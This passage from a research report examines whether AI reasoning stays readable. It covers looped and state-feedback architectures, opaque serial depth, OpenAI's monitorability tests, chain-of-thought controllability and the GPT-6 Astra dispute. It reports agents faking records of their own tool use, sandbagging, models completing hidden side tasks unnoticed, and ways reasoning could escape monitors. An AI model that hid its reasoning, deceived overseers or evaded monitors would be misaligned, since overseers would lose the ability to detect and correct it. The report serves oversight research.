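where *W*ₕ and *W*ₑ are tables of learned numbers, σ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The state supplies the content and the token acts as a filter on it. Someone reading the transcript would still see an ordinary chain of thought.

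Wang and colleagues correctly say that their design does not add to the total depth of computation. With or without the feedback, the longest chain of computation is roughly the number of layers times the number of tokens. But in a full-bandwidth transformer, that chain no longer has to pass through the tokens and can run entirely in internal states.

Designs of this kind used to be hard to train. A standard transformer trains quickly because it can process every position in a text at once, but with feedback, each position has to wait for the one before it to finish. Wang and colleagues avoid this wait by running the whole text through the model two or three times, giving each position the state that the position before it reached on the previous run. They trained the model in the ordinary way for the first 75% of training, then added the extra runs. When they used at most two runs, the model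 became unstable if it used its own states for longer than it had in training. Using three runs in 3% of the batches was enough to keep it stable.

A laboratory could therefore start from an ordinary, partly trained model and add the feedback late. Anyone who checked the architecture only at the start of training would miss the change.

With the feedback, models with one billion parameters matched or approached standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. This is an attractive gain, since the feedback added less than 1% to the computation for each token. The models also often wrote shorter reasoning, as Wang and colleagues expected if some of the reasoning had moved out of the text, though they call this evidence preliminary.

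In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues went further with a design that lets every part of the network use what the deeper layers computed for the previous token. A 1.6-billion-parameter version performed as well as a standard model trained on 1.38 times as much text. In a 4-billion-parameter version, average accuracy over 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. Generating text took about 1.1% more computation.

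They also tested which layer's state is the most useful to pass on. In both models they tried, a layer somewhat below the top did better than the top layer itself. Their explanation is that the top layer specialises in predicting the next token, which the model is about to receive anyway, while the layers beneath it contain intermediate work that the token leaves out. If so, training will favour passing on the information that a reader of the text cannot see.

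All these experiments used small models, and a gain of two percentage points at 4 billion parameters might shrink or grow at the size of a leading commercial system. Interest in such designs is increasing, however. Xiong and colleagues list nine others that pass states from earlier tokens to later ones, eight of them from 2025 or 2026. The list includes work from ByteDance and Microsoft.

### Memories and messages that are not text

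AI agents are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, often in groups. They currently usually use text to leave notes for later sessions and to communicate with each other. Either practice could change even if the model's layers stayed the same.

An agent could store some of its internal states at the end of one session and load them at the start of the next, instead of summarising its work in words and rebuilding its understanding from the summary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if a model can repeatedly load saved states, reason further and save the result, there is no limit to how much unreadable reasoning from earlier sessions may have contributed to the latest saved states.

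Agents could exchange internal states in the same way. They would likely benefit from sending 18,432 bits instead of 18, because the sender would not have to compress its work into words and the receiver would not have to reconstruct it. Gains have been measured for looping and feedback, but not yet for this. Redwood Research thinks that the hard part is building models that reason at length in internal states, and that connecting them to each other afterwards may be very easy.

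A model can also store information in its own parameters. Some experimental systems keep training while they work on a task, and each update to their parameters can carry information from the top layer back to the bottom in a form that nobody can read. Redwood Research is less worried about the simplest version, in which the model only trains to predict the text it is given. It worries more about systems that have been trained to make useful updates, because that training directly rewards storing information in an unreadable form. Redwood does not count ordinary retraining between tasks as part of a model's reasoning.

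### Counting the unwritten steps

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of sequential computation a model can perform without passing through a readable step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it using a notion from complexity theory. This is more exact than counting layers, because designers do not agree on what a layer is, and some layers do much more computation than others.

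A network can be treated as a circuit of very simple operations, called gates. A gate may combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes a depth of only 10, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on. In general, a sum of *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*. Widening a network therefore adds little to its depth.

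A small network shows how the count works. It takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number.

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result, for a depth of 2.
- Each unit in the second multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies a function (1), for a depth of 4.
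- The output unit multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9.

Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth = the minimum, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the function, of the longest path in the circuit.

The condition on size excludes an enormous table listing the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but useless as a guide to reasoning. To measure *opaque* depth, the analyst marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as written tokens, and finds the greatest depth between one marked point and the next.

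Nobody can search all the circuits in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out the depth of one good circuit, which gives an upper bound. They have also published a program that does this in seconds. Its results are about 28% higher than their careful hand calculations.

### Deciding what counts as readable

The measured opaque depth depends heavily on which points the analyst marks as readable. If the analyst counts COCONUT's internal states as readable because some technique can partly translate them into words, COCONUT's opaque depth falls to that of an ordinary transformer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model from what they see at a point, or by examining what training shaped that point to do, but they leave the final choice to judgment.

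Redwood Research published a stricter rule on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release. A point counts as readable only if:

- the model first learned to produce text, or other material that people understand, at that point;
- it can put out nothing there except tokens whose meaning comes from that early training;
- nobody has since altered the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

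COCONUT fails the second condition because its states are not tokens. A model that invents its own extra tokens to reason with also fails it. Without the third condition, a developer could train a translator to turn internal states into paragraphs of English and back without loss, and then claim that the model reasoned in English, even though the paragraphs would only be a code for the states.

Redwood Research calls its version of this measure NLS depth. An analyst can work it out before training begins, from the architecture, the training plan and the way the developer intends to run the model. Behavioural tests need a finished model, so the laboratory can run them only after it has paid for training.

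### Values for open models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 family, each at the longest text the model accepts.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, by hand | By program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text affects depth even less. The hand calculation puts the smallest model's depth at 4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 to the depth.

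Redwood Research calculates a depth of 1,954 for the same small model. Twenty-two of its layers look back over only a short stretch of text and contribute 73 each, four look back over the whole text and contribute 79 each, and choosing the token adds 32. The total is less than half of DeepMind's because Redwood allows a gate to perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several. Numbers from the two methods therefore cannot be compared. Redwood suggests that a company with a secret architecture report its depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist made roughly this kind of comparison when answering questions about Astra.

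No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's method, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has also grown slowly. In open models, it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If that continues and developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and take three to four years to double, whereas a developer could double it at once by looping.

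Two recent models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are deeper than their number of layers would suggest. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that carries information from token to token, which Redwood Research finds somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a long routine that rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each of its 61 layers runs this routine twice, which adds up to a depth of 12,200. The routine uses no learned parameters and could not contain a plan, so Redwood treats the high score as a flaw in its definition of depth.

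### A worked example

If each layer counts as one step, a hypothetical model with 100 layers can carry out a chain of 100 steps between two written tokens.

Suppose the designers run a block of 50 of the model's 100 layers three times and the other 50 layers once. The total is then 50 + 3 × 50 = 200 steps. If they instead run every layer once but feed the full internal state forward at every token, the chain no longer has to stop at a token, so over 1,000 tokens it can reach 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 steps.

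Redwood's formula for a standard transformer turns these counts into estimates of the real measure. Depth is roughly

*L* × (4 × log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width of the internal states and *S* the length of the text, with the logarithms rounded up. If the invented model has a width of 8,192 and accepts 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

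| Invented design | Layers in a row | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 layers | 100 | 8,600 |
| 50 layers once, 50 layers three times | 200 | 17,200 |
| 100 layers, states fed forward over 1,000 tokens | up to 100,000 | up to 8,600,000 |

The ratios between the designs stay the same. The formula is useful for comparing models whose layers differ in width or kind, because a simple count weights those layers equally.

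The looped model is twice as deep as the standard one, but it still writes a token every 200 steps. A safety case that assumed any plan of more than 100 steps must leave a trace in the text could be updated by raising the figure to 200 and checking whether anything dangerous can be planned in that many steps. The model with feedback has no fixed limit, because its unwritten chain lengthens with every token it produces. After 10,000 tokens the limit would be a million steps, so the longest and hardest tasks would allow the most hidden reasoning.

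The boundary between the two is not perfectly sharp, and for looped models the number of repetitions matters more than the label. A designer could loop a block a thousand times, so Redwood Research says that looping may raise depth moderately or enormously.

### What the measure leaves out

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much sequential reasoning a model could hide, and a model may use much less. In one of their failed training runs, Geiping and colleagues found that the model had learned to ignore the state coming back from its own loop, and it predicted text equally well with one repetition or 32. Its depth at 32 repetitions would still have looked alarming. A model may also write down reasoning out of habit when it could have done that reasoning internally.

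A low value also provides little reassurance, because the measure covers the threat from architecture but misses most other threats to readable reasoning. Redwood Research made the measure insensitive to ordinary training so that the value would be known in advance. The depth therefore stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, if a developer penalises long or incriminating reasoning, or if a developer trains the model to do several written steps in a single pass. All of these could make the text less informative.

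Depth may also understate how hard it is to read the reasoning of some architectures. Certain text diffusion models draft a whole passage and then repeatedly revise all of it. Their depth is low because each draft consists of ordinary tokens, but Redwood Research suspects that a series of half-finished drafts would be harder to follow than reasoning written from beginning to end.

Opaque depth can also miss hidden communication between agents. Suppose 100 agents, each with an opaque depth of 100,000, work in parallel and write to each other in English, so people can read everything that passes between them. If the agents exchange internal states instead, they can coordinate out of sight, yet the longest chain may hardly grow because they are working side by side. Redwood Research acknowledges this limitation and proposes a second measure, the total amount of computation in any group of models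 that communicate without readable text. In the example, that total would rise a hundredfold.

Unreadable memories, by contrast, raise opaque depth. If standard transformers pass such memories from one session to the next, each session lengthens the chain of unreadable computation, even though the models have little opaque depth of their own. A developer that reported only the depth of a single forward pass would miss the increase.

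### Which changes matter most

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues assess oversight more broadly in *Loss of Oversight*, a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profits about how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. They treat memory as a separate source of evidence, alongside a model's behaviour, chain of thought, internal states and training for honesty. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

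In a summary of the report, Taylor describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors currently have. Among architectural changes, Taylor singles out memories stored as lists of numbers and models that keep updating their parameters between sessions. These get far less public attention than looping, but they would affect records that investigators rely on after something goes wrong. Methods for examining internal states directly are not yet mature enough to compensate.

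The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in internal states will take over. Their disagreement is reasonable, because the experiments are small and show modest gains, and there is little public information about what the largest companies are building. Taylor also says, in a personal comment, that the main problem is that models are becoming generally better at evading oversight and recognising their situation, and are taking on work that people find hard to check. Changes of architecture are a lesser problem, but they are more sudden and may be easier to prevent.

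The report recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible. They should also measure what their models can do in a single forward pass, it says, because they cannot calculate from depth alone how much of that depth a model has learned to use.

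## Testing whether written reasoning still reveals misconduct

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model could reason without writing anything down. Only tests on the finished model can show how much its written reasoning still reveals. In December 2025, OpenAI published a suite of 13 such tests, run in 24 task environments. It has since reported suite results for several of its models.

In each test, one model does a task while a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and tries to infer a fact about the first model's behaviour. The testers establish that fact separately, so they can score the monitor's answers. A low score can mean that the reasoning left something out or that the monitor failed to understand it.

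### Three kinds of test

In an intervention evaluation, testers change something in the model's environment and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model. One version uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testers ask each question many times, with and without a hint that points to an answer. If the model picks the hinted answer more often when it sees the hint, the hint is influencing it, and the monitor should find signs of this in the reasoning.

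A process evaluation uses tasks that have only a few valid solutions. For some of the physics questions in GPQA, experts have listed the theorems that each solution requires. The monitor predicts which theorems the model used, and the testers check whether these include every theorem needed for one of the solutions.

In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor predicts something about the model's response. One test asks the model about a chart but leaves out the image. An honest model would say the chart is missing. The monitor has to predict whether the model will do so or mislead the user by answering anyway. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, ran versions of all three tests on 12 models, using a monitor that never saw the final answer.

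Tests of neutral behaviour, such as using a theorem, remain usable when a model misbehaves too rarely to provide many examples. OpenAI concedes that nobody knows how well these tests predict real failures.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for calculating the score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, but withheld the tests that rely on private or restricted data. They also committed OpenAI to reporting monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer" in its safety strategy. This condition weakens the promise, because OpenAI might decide to rely on something else, and stop reporting, just as the results got worse.

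Other developers can now use the same method. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size whose full chain of thought can be inspected. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests and on one test of gaming a task. Testers can make such comparisons only when they can see the full reasoning, and OpenAI's comparison with other companies' models included only those whose full reasoning was visible.

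### Scoring the monitor

The suite's main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of good runs that it clears. Suppose the testers have 100 runs of each kind. A monitor that catches 90 of the bad runs and clears 80 of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, so the monitor catches only 60 bad runs but still clears 80 good ones, the score falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

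Multiplying the rates gives a monitor that flags every run a score of zero, because it clears no good runs. A monitor that flagged runs by coin toss would score 0.25, so 0.48 is closer to guesswork than it may look.

The score does not reflect how rare misconduct is. The table uses invented rates of misconduct to show how the monitor that scored 0.72 would perform on 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that are bad | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
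|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

The score is 0.72 in every row, but in the last row, staff would have to review about 2,000 alarms to find nine real cases. The score also gives missed bad runs and false alarms equal weight. A monitor that caught 80 bad runs and cleared 90 good ones would also get 0.72, although it missed twice as many bad runs as the first. The score doesn't distinguish a minor lapse from an attempt to disable a safeguard either.

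### When there is little to detect

The calculation is harder for intervention tests, because a model may pick the hinted answer even without the hint. Guan and colleagues ask each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the model picks the hinted answer 18 times with the hint (60%) and 6 times without it (20%), the hint adds 40 percentage points, so only about two-thirds of the 18 answers (0.4 ÷ 0.6) are due to it. The score allows for this because a monitor should not be expected to find traces of the hint in answers the model would have given anyway.

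Chance can also make a hint appear to have an effect when it has none. The model might pick the hinted answer 17 times with such a hint and 14 times without it. OpenAI's original method kept every question with an apparent positive effect, including questions like this one, so the monitor's score fell when it failed to find an influence that didn't exist.

In an OpenAI test of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, monitorability seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run. This was a false alarm. When Guan and colleagues looked at the samples, they found that the model was often just getting questions wrong, not sandbagging.

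Guan and colleagues therefore changed the method. They now randomly divide each set of 30 answers into groups of 18 and 12. They count the intervention as having a real effect only if the difference in the group of 18 exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. If it does, they calculate the score from the other 12 answers, so that a chance result in the first group cannot inflate the score. They report no score if fewer than 10% of the questions qualify. Under the new rule, the later part of the sandbagging run has no valid score.

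Anyone who writes a minimum score into an outcome commitment would therefore have to decide what happens when there is no valid score. A missing score might mean that the model has stopped misbehaving, or only that the test no longer provokes misconduct. Developers would also need to agree on which cases count. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, for example, uses a cut-off of 5%, so its scores and OpenAI's may be based on different selections of cases.

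### What OpenAI found, and the price of monitorability

OpenAI concluded in December 2025 that most leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly easily, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked better than watching only actions and outputs. Results were generally good, but there were exceptions. For example, monitors did very poorly on Scruples, which tests whether they can tell when a model has changed a moral judgment to please the user.

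In a separate test, reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-5.5 monitored for sabotage. At a 1.5% false alarm rate, it caught 99% of sabotage cases when given both reasoning and actions, but 56% when given only actions (a g-mean² of about 0.98 and 0.55, respectively). This result will not hold for every pair of models, since the AI Security Institute's monitor missed more violations when given the reasoning.

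Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. To get more text from the models, OpenAI asked them follow-up questions, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint. This generally improved monitoring, especially when a model had reasoned only briefly at first. The reasoning a model wrote before its follow-up answer was more useful to the monitor than the answer alone. OpenAI inferred that the models disclosed little to users but more in their chains of thought.

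Monitorability rose early in the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined, then changed little. The company warned that much larger runs might still reduce it.

OpenAI also trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times the initial training compute of the smallest, and tested each at several lengths of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing the reasoning down.

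The smaller model needs more computing power to reach the same result, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 10 units of computing per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, for a total of 16,000 units. The small model therefore uses 60% more computing, and the monitor has eight times as much text to read.

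Choosing the small model can also mean giving up some capability. If the developer gave the large model the same 16,000 units, it could reason for longer and might do slightly better than the small one.

A figure like this would make it easier to judge whether all else is equal, as the Frontier Model Forum's norm on architecture requires. A laboratory could compare a looped model with a standard one of equal ability and publish the extra cost of the more readable design. Outsiders could then debate whether an extra 60%, for example, is too much.

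OpenAI's experiment doesn't provide that figure. The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend. It measured ability mainly in mathematics, science and coding, and left out the time users would spend waiting for the longer reasoning.

### Can a model control what it writes?

A model could also become harder to monitor by choosing what to put in its chain of thought. OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models had little such control came from the CoT-Control study. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes 14,076 tasks, each of which combines a problem with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. Other instructions tell it to add a phrase or write only in lower case.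 The score is the share of attempts in which the model complies.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions about how to write their reasoning. The models generally understood the instructions, and many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking one, then kept breaking it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning but 61.9% in its final answers.

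Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. Models also had less control on problems they could not solve without written reasoning. This is encouraging for monitoring, because those problems are where the chain of thought matters most.

But the low scores were easy to raise. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in work published by METR, found that a small amount of extra training raised the average for four open models from 2.9% to 8.8%. Scores for OpenAI's own models had also risen, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Van Deventer and colleagues raised the average from 7.8% to 49.0% for one model and from 2.9% to 37.4% for another without retraining either. These scores came from a slightly different set of instructions, but they suggest that the original tests underestimated what models could do.

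It is less clear that more control makes a model harder to monitor, and Nishimura-Gasparian did not show that it does. Van Deventer and colleagues compared the two properties across their 12 models. On the physics test, models that were better at leaving out words or first-person phrases tended to be harder to monitor (correlations of −0.55 and −0.37), while those better at adding material or changing the style tended to be easier to monitor (correlations between 0.29 and 0.74). The pattern did not hold on every test, and the evidence is weak because there were so few models, many of them close to the top or bottom of the scale.

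A single controllability score therefore mixes abilities that may be largely unrelated. A model that can reason in capital letters can't necessarily hide a plan, and one that can't do this may still be able to leave out an incriminating step. OpenAI treats the score as an early warning, which seems reasonable, and promised to report it for future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, which triggered that warning.

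### What can a model do without writing?

CoT-Control cannot detect misconduct that a model works out entirely in its internal states, as one of its authors acknowledged in reply to a reader. Researchers study that possibility by measuring no-CoT capability, what a model can do when it writes no reasoning before its answer. They often express it as a time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

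To estimate the horizon, the researchers collect problems and estimate how long people need for each. They have the model answer at once. In 31 of the 37 benchmarks behind the Astra estimate, the answer is a single token, so the model has only one forward pass to work it out. The other six allow longer answers, such as a computer program, but no reasoning beforehand. The researchers correct the scores for lucky guesses and fit a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. One way to write it is

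*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

A model with a 3-minute horizon and a *k* of 0.5 would succeed at 67% of tasks that take people 45 seconds, 33% of those that take 12 minutes and 20% of those that take 48 minutes. Because the curve is so flat, the model can still complete some tasks much longer than its horizon. A developer worried about a rare but disastrous act would care about the 20% success rate at 48 minutes as well as the 50% rate that defines the horizon.

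GPT-5.5's estimated horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The interval is wide partly because the model's abilities were uneven. Without written reasoning, it solved every arithmetic question and 39% of the competition mathematics problems, but only 1% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

The method also needs hard enough tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few failures to locate the curve. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which cut its estimated time horizon from 150 minutes to about 19. One reader objected that Astra might well succeed at some two-hour tasks, and that it has no well-defined horizon because its success doesn't fall smoothly with task length. The researchers agreed that they needed more benchmarks with longer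 tasks. Until those exist, results for each kind of task are more informative than one overall number.

A long horizon undermines the argument that a model has to write its reasoning down, at least for tasks like those in the test. It does not show that the model reasons silently when it is free to write, or that it has anything to hide. A short horizon supports the argument but does not prove it, because the benchmarks are largely puzzles and exam questions, and planning an escape from a company's servers may require different skills. Another reader pointed out that a model on a long assignment could reason silently many times, each time doing work that would take a human a few minutes. For a safety case like Schulz's, the developer would do better to test whether the model can do the dangerous task itself without written reasoning.

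### When a model has a reason to hide

In most of these tests, the model has little to gain from concealment. For example, it loses nothing by mentioning that it used a hint on a science question. A good score shows that the monitor can follow the model's reasoning under those conditions, but a model trying to avoid detection might leave out the passages the monitor relied on.

Chen and colleagues tried to approximate this situation by telling models that someone was monitoring them, which raised controllability by up to 4 percentage points. But this warning does not give a model a motive to hide its reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that current models seem to have no reason to evade monitors, and that even when researchers give them one, a model may fail because it is unreliable or because it honestly reports what it is doing. A failed attempt therefore does not show whether the model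 was unable to hide its reasoning or did not really try.

SHADE-Arena addresses the problem more directly by giving a model a hidden side task to complete without a monitor noticing. A reader of their post argued that this was closer to the real danger and cited success rates of 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the models are still following instructions, so the test measures how well they evade the monitor, not how likely they are to try.

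Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI looks for signs of this by checking whether a model writes about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. After publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised it to stress that this check covers only what appears in the chain of thought, so it would miss a model that thought about the test without writing that down. The check is least reliable for a model that does much of its reasoning internally.

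*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which monitoring failed even though the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. A model may need to write down most of a calculation and still omit the influence that the monitor is looking for. A developer relying on Schulz's argument would therefore have to test whether the model can leave the dangerous part out of its written reasoning.

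Finally, testers can score a monitor only on behaviour they have defined in advance. OpenAI's suite covers several kinds of misconduct, including flattery, bias, sandbagging and cheating on tasks, but the company acknowledges that many others remain untested. It built its new tests for long-running models only after staff had seen such a model fail in use.

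## GPT-6 Astra: what was reported, what OpenAI answered and what its tests showed

OpenAI ran its monitorability suite on GPT-6 Astra and published the results on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. People had already been arguing about Astra for two days because of a news report about its architecture.

### The report and the reply

On Tuesday 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which loops the model's internal states through the same layers. The Information cited an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that the technique had improved the model's performance and that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) and other outlets soon repeated the story.

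The article was more measured than many of the reactions to it. It said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, and that the loss of legibility was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. People inside and outside OpenAI were worried about developers who might take the technique much further.

In these first hours, before OpenAI had replied, Steven Adler said the company seemed to be crossing a red line, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Those agents had also faked records of their own tool use, and Greenblatt argued that agents able to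 reason at length internally could have planned an elaborate false record without the plan appearing in their text. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was concerned that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence enormously and make chain-of-thought monitoring useless.

Jakub Pachocki responded on X about four hours after the story appeared, writing that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but for reasons unrelated to architecture.

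### How much the depth figure settles

Pachocki's figure rules out the worst interpretation of the report, that Astra loops hundreds of times between one written token and the next. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (a number invented for illustration), Astra could pass through at most about 200 layers between tokens, far fewer than that much looping would involve.

But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders know Astra's depth only relative to an undisclosed figure. Pachocki also did not explain how he measured depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post published the next day, estimates that Astra runs its layers three or four times. The reasoning is that a single pass is probably shallower than GPT-4, though not by more than half, and that all the passes together are at most twice as deep as GPT-4. If one pass is half as deep as GPT-4, four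 passes reach that limit. The estimate is a guess, and it assumes that Astra loops its whole stack of layers.

Greenblatt welcomed the figure but pointed out that it was consistent with Astra having a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could deploy the same model at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design made greater depth the natural way to improve the next model. He also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's system card later addressed the last question, but Pachocki's statement did not answer the other two.

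The forum post is fairly reassuring about the next model. Its author had an AI model summarize the research literature, and the summary shows that larger looped models have used fewer loops. One with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 loops in training, while the largest so far, with 20 billion, uses two. If many loops bring little benefit in large models, developers have little reason to add them. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this trend holds for models as large as Astra.

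Even doubling a model's depth may matter. The post cites an estimate that a model's no-CoT time horizon doubles with 30% more layers. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. The post's author has little confidence in the exact number and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked specialists in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind, and they told him that a limit on depth means little unless it is very low.

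### What OpenAI confirmed

The table separates the claims about Astra by who stands behind them.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information's unnamed source; OpenAI staff did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | The Information; OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn |
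| The method resembles the one Geiping and colleagues published | The Information |
| Astra's monitorability fell | OpenAI's system card |
| Architecture did not cause the rise in CoT controllability | OpenAI, which is "quite confident" |

OpenAI has come close to confirming that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping. Pachocki's own statement gives a depth but doesn't mention loops. The system card's discussion of monitorability mentions only "any architectural changes", which leaves open whether there were any. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, said he would neither confirm nor deny the report, explaining that publishing technical methods helps competitors catch up.

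Some of the dispute was about what "neuralese" means. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes neuralese recurrence as sending a finished thought back to the first layer instead of writing it down. By that definition, even a few loops might count. Micah Carroll of OpenAI denied that the company was using neuralese models. His denial fits the report only if the word means long reasoning that replaces the text. Some press coverage added to the confusion. Kahn writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer, but Astra also writes chains of thought, some very long.

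Raschka similarly objects that repeating layers adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. A model that computes more internally may need fewer written steps, but a larger standard model would have the same effect. This is a good reason not to treat looping as uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's concern about a dial, because nobody can make a standard model deeper by running it for longer.

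### Who changed their view

Pachocki's statement quickly reassured some people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true". Afterwards he wrote that the news was great and the increase in depth seemed minor, though he still urged companies to go no further in this direction. The forum post's author was also less worried, but still concerned that later models might loop much more.

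Others accepted the figure but kept their objections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers but thought a slide towards many loops would be extremely bad. Shlegeris had objected to what the technique made possible, which a low figure for one model does not change. Adler, who had hoped the report was mistaken, went on to back Jasmine Wang's call for laboratories to jointly rule out neuralese.

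OpenAI staff disagreed about how much readable reasoning mattered. Achiam argued that it had always been too fragile to be an acceptable backstop for long-term safety, and that nobody should make preserving it a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that just because something will eventually fail is no reason to break it early, while it is useful and has no replacement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, agreed with Achiam that readable reasoning was fragile but called it "insane" to kick away "the rickety scaffolding before we have something better".

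Achiam may be right about the long term, but that would not justify giving up CoT monitoring in 2026, when OpenAI was still using it to look for misconduct and had nothing as useful to replace it. On the day of The Information's report, the company promised to deploy Astra "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring", a promise that Gizmodo called vague.

### Results when Astra had no reason to hide

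The argument had been about Astra's design, but the system card reported tests of its behaviour. OpenAI first tested monitorability without encouraging the model to hide anything, and compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning grew longer. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions also did worse on Astra. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra, but across the test suite such monitors were still much less effective than those that could read the reasoning.

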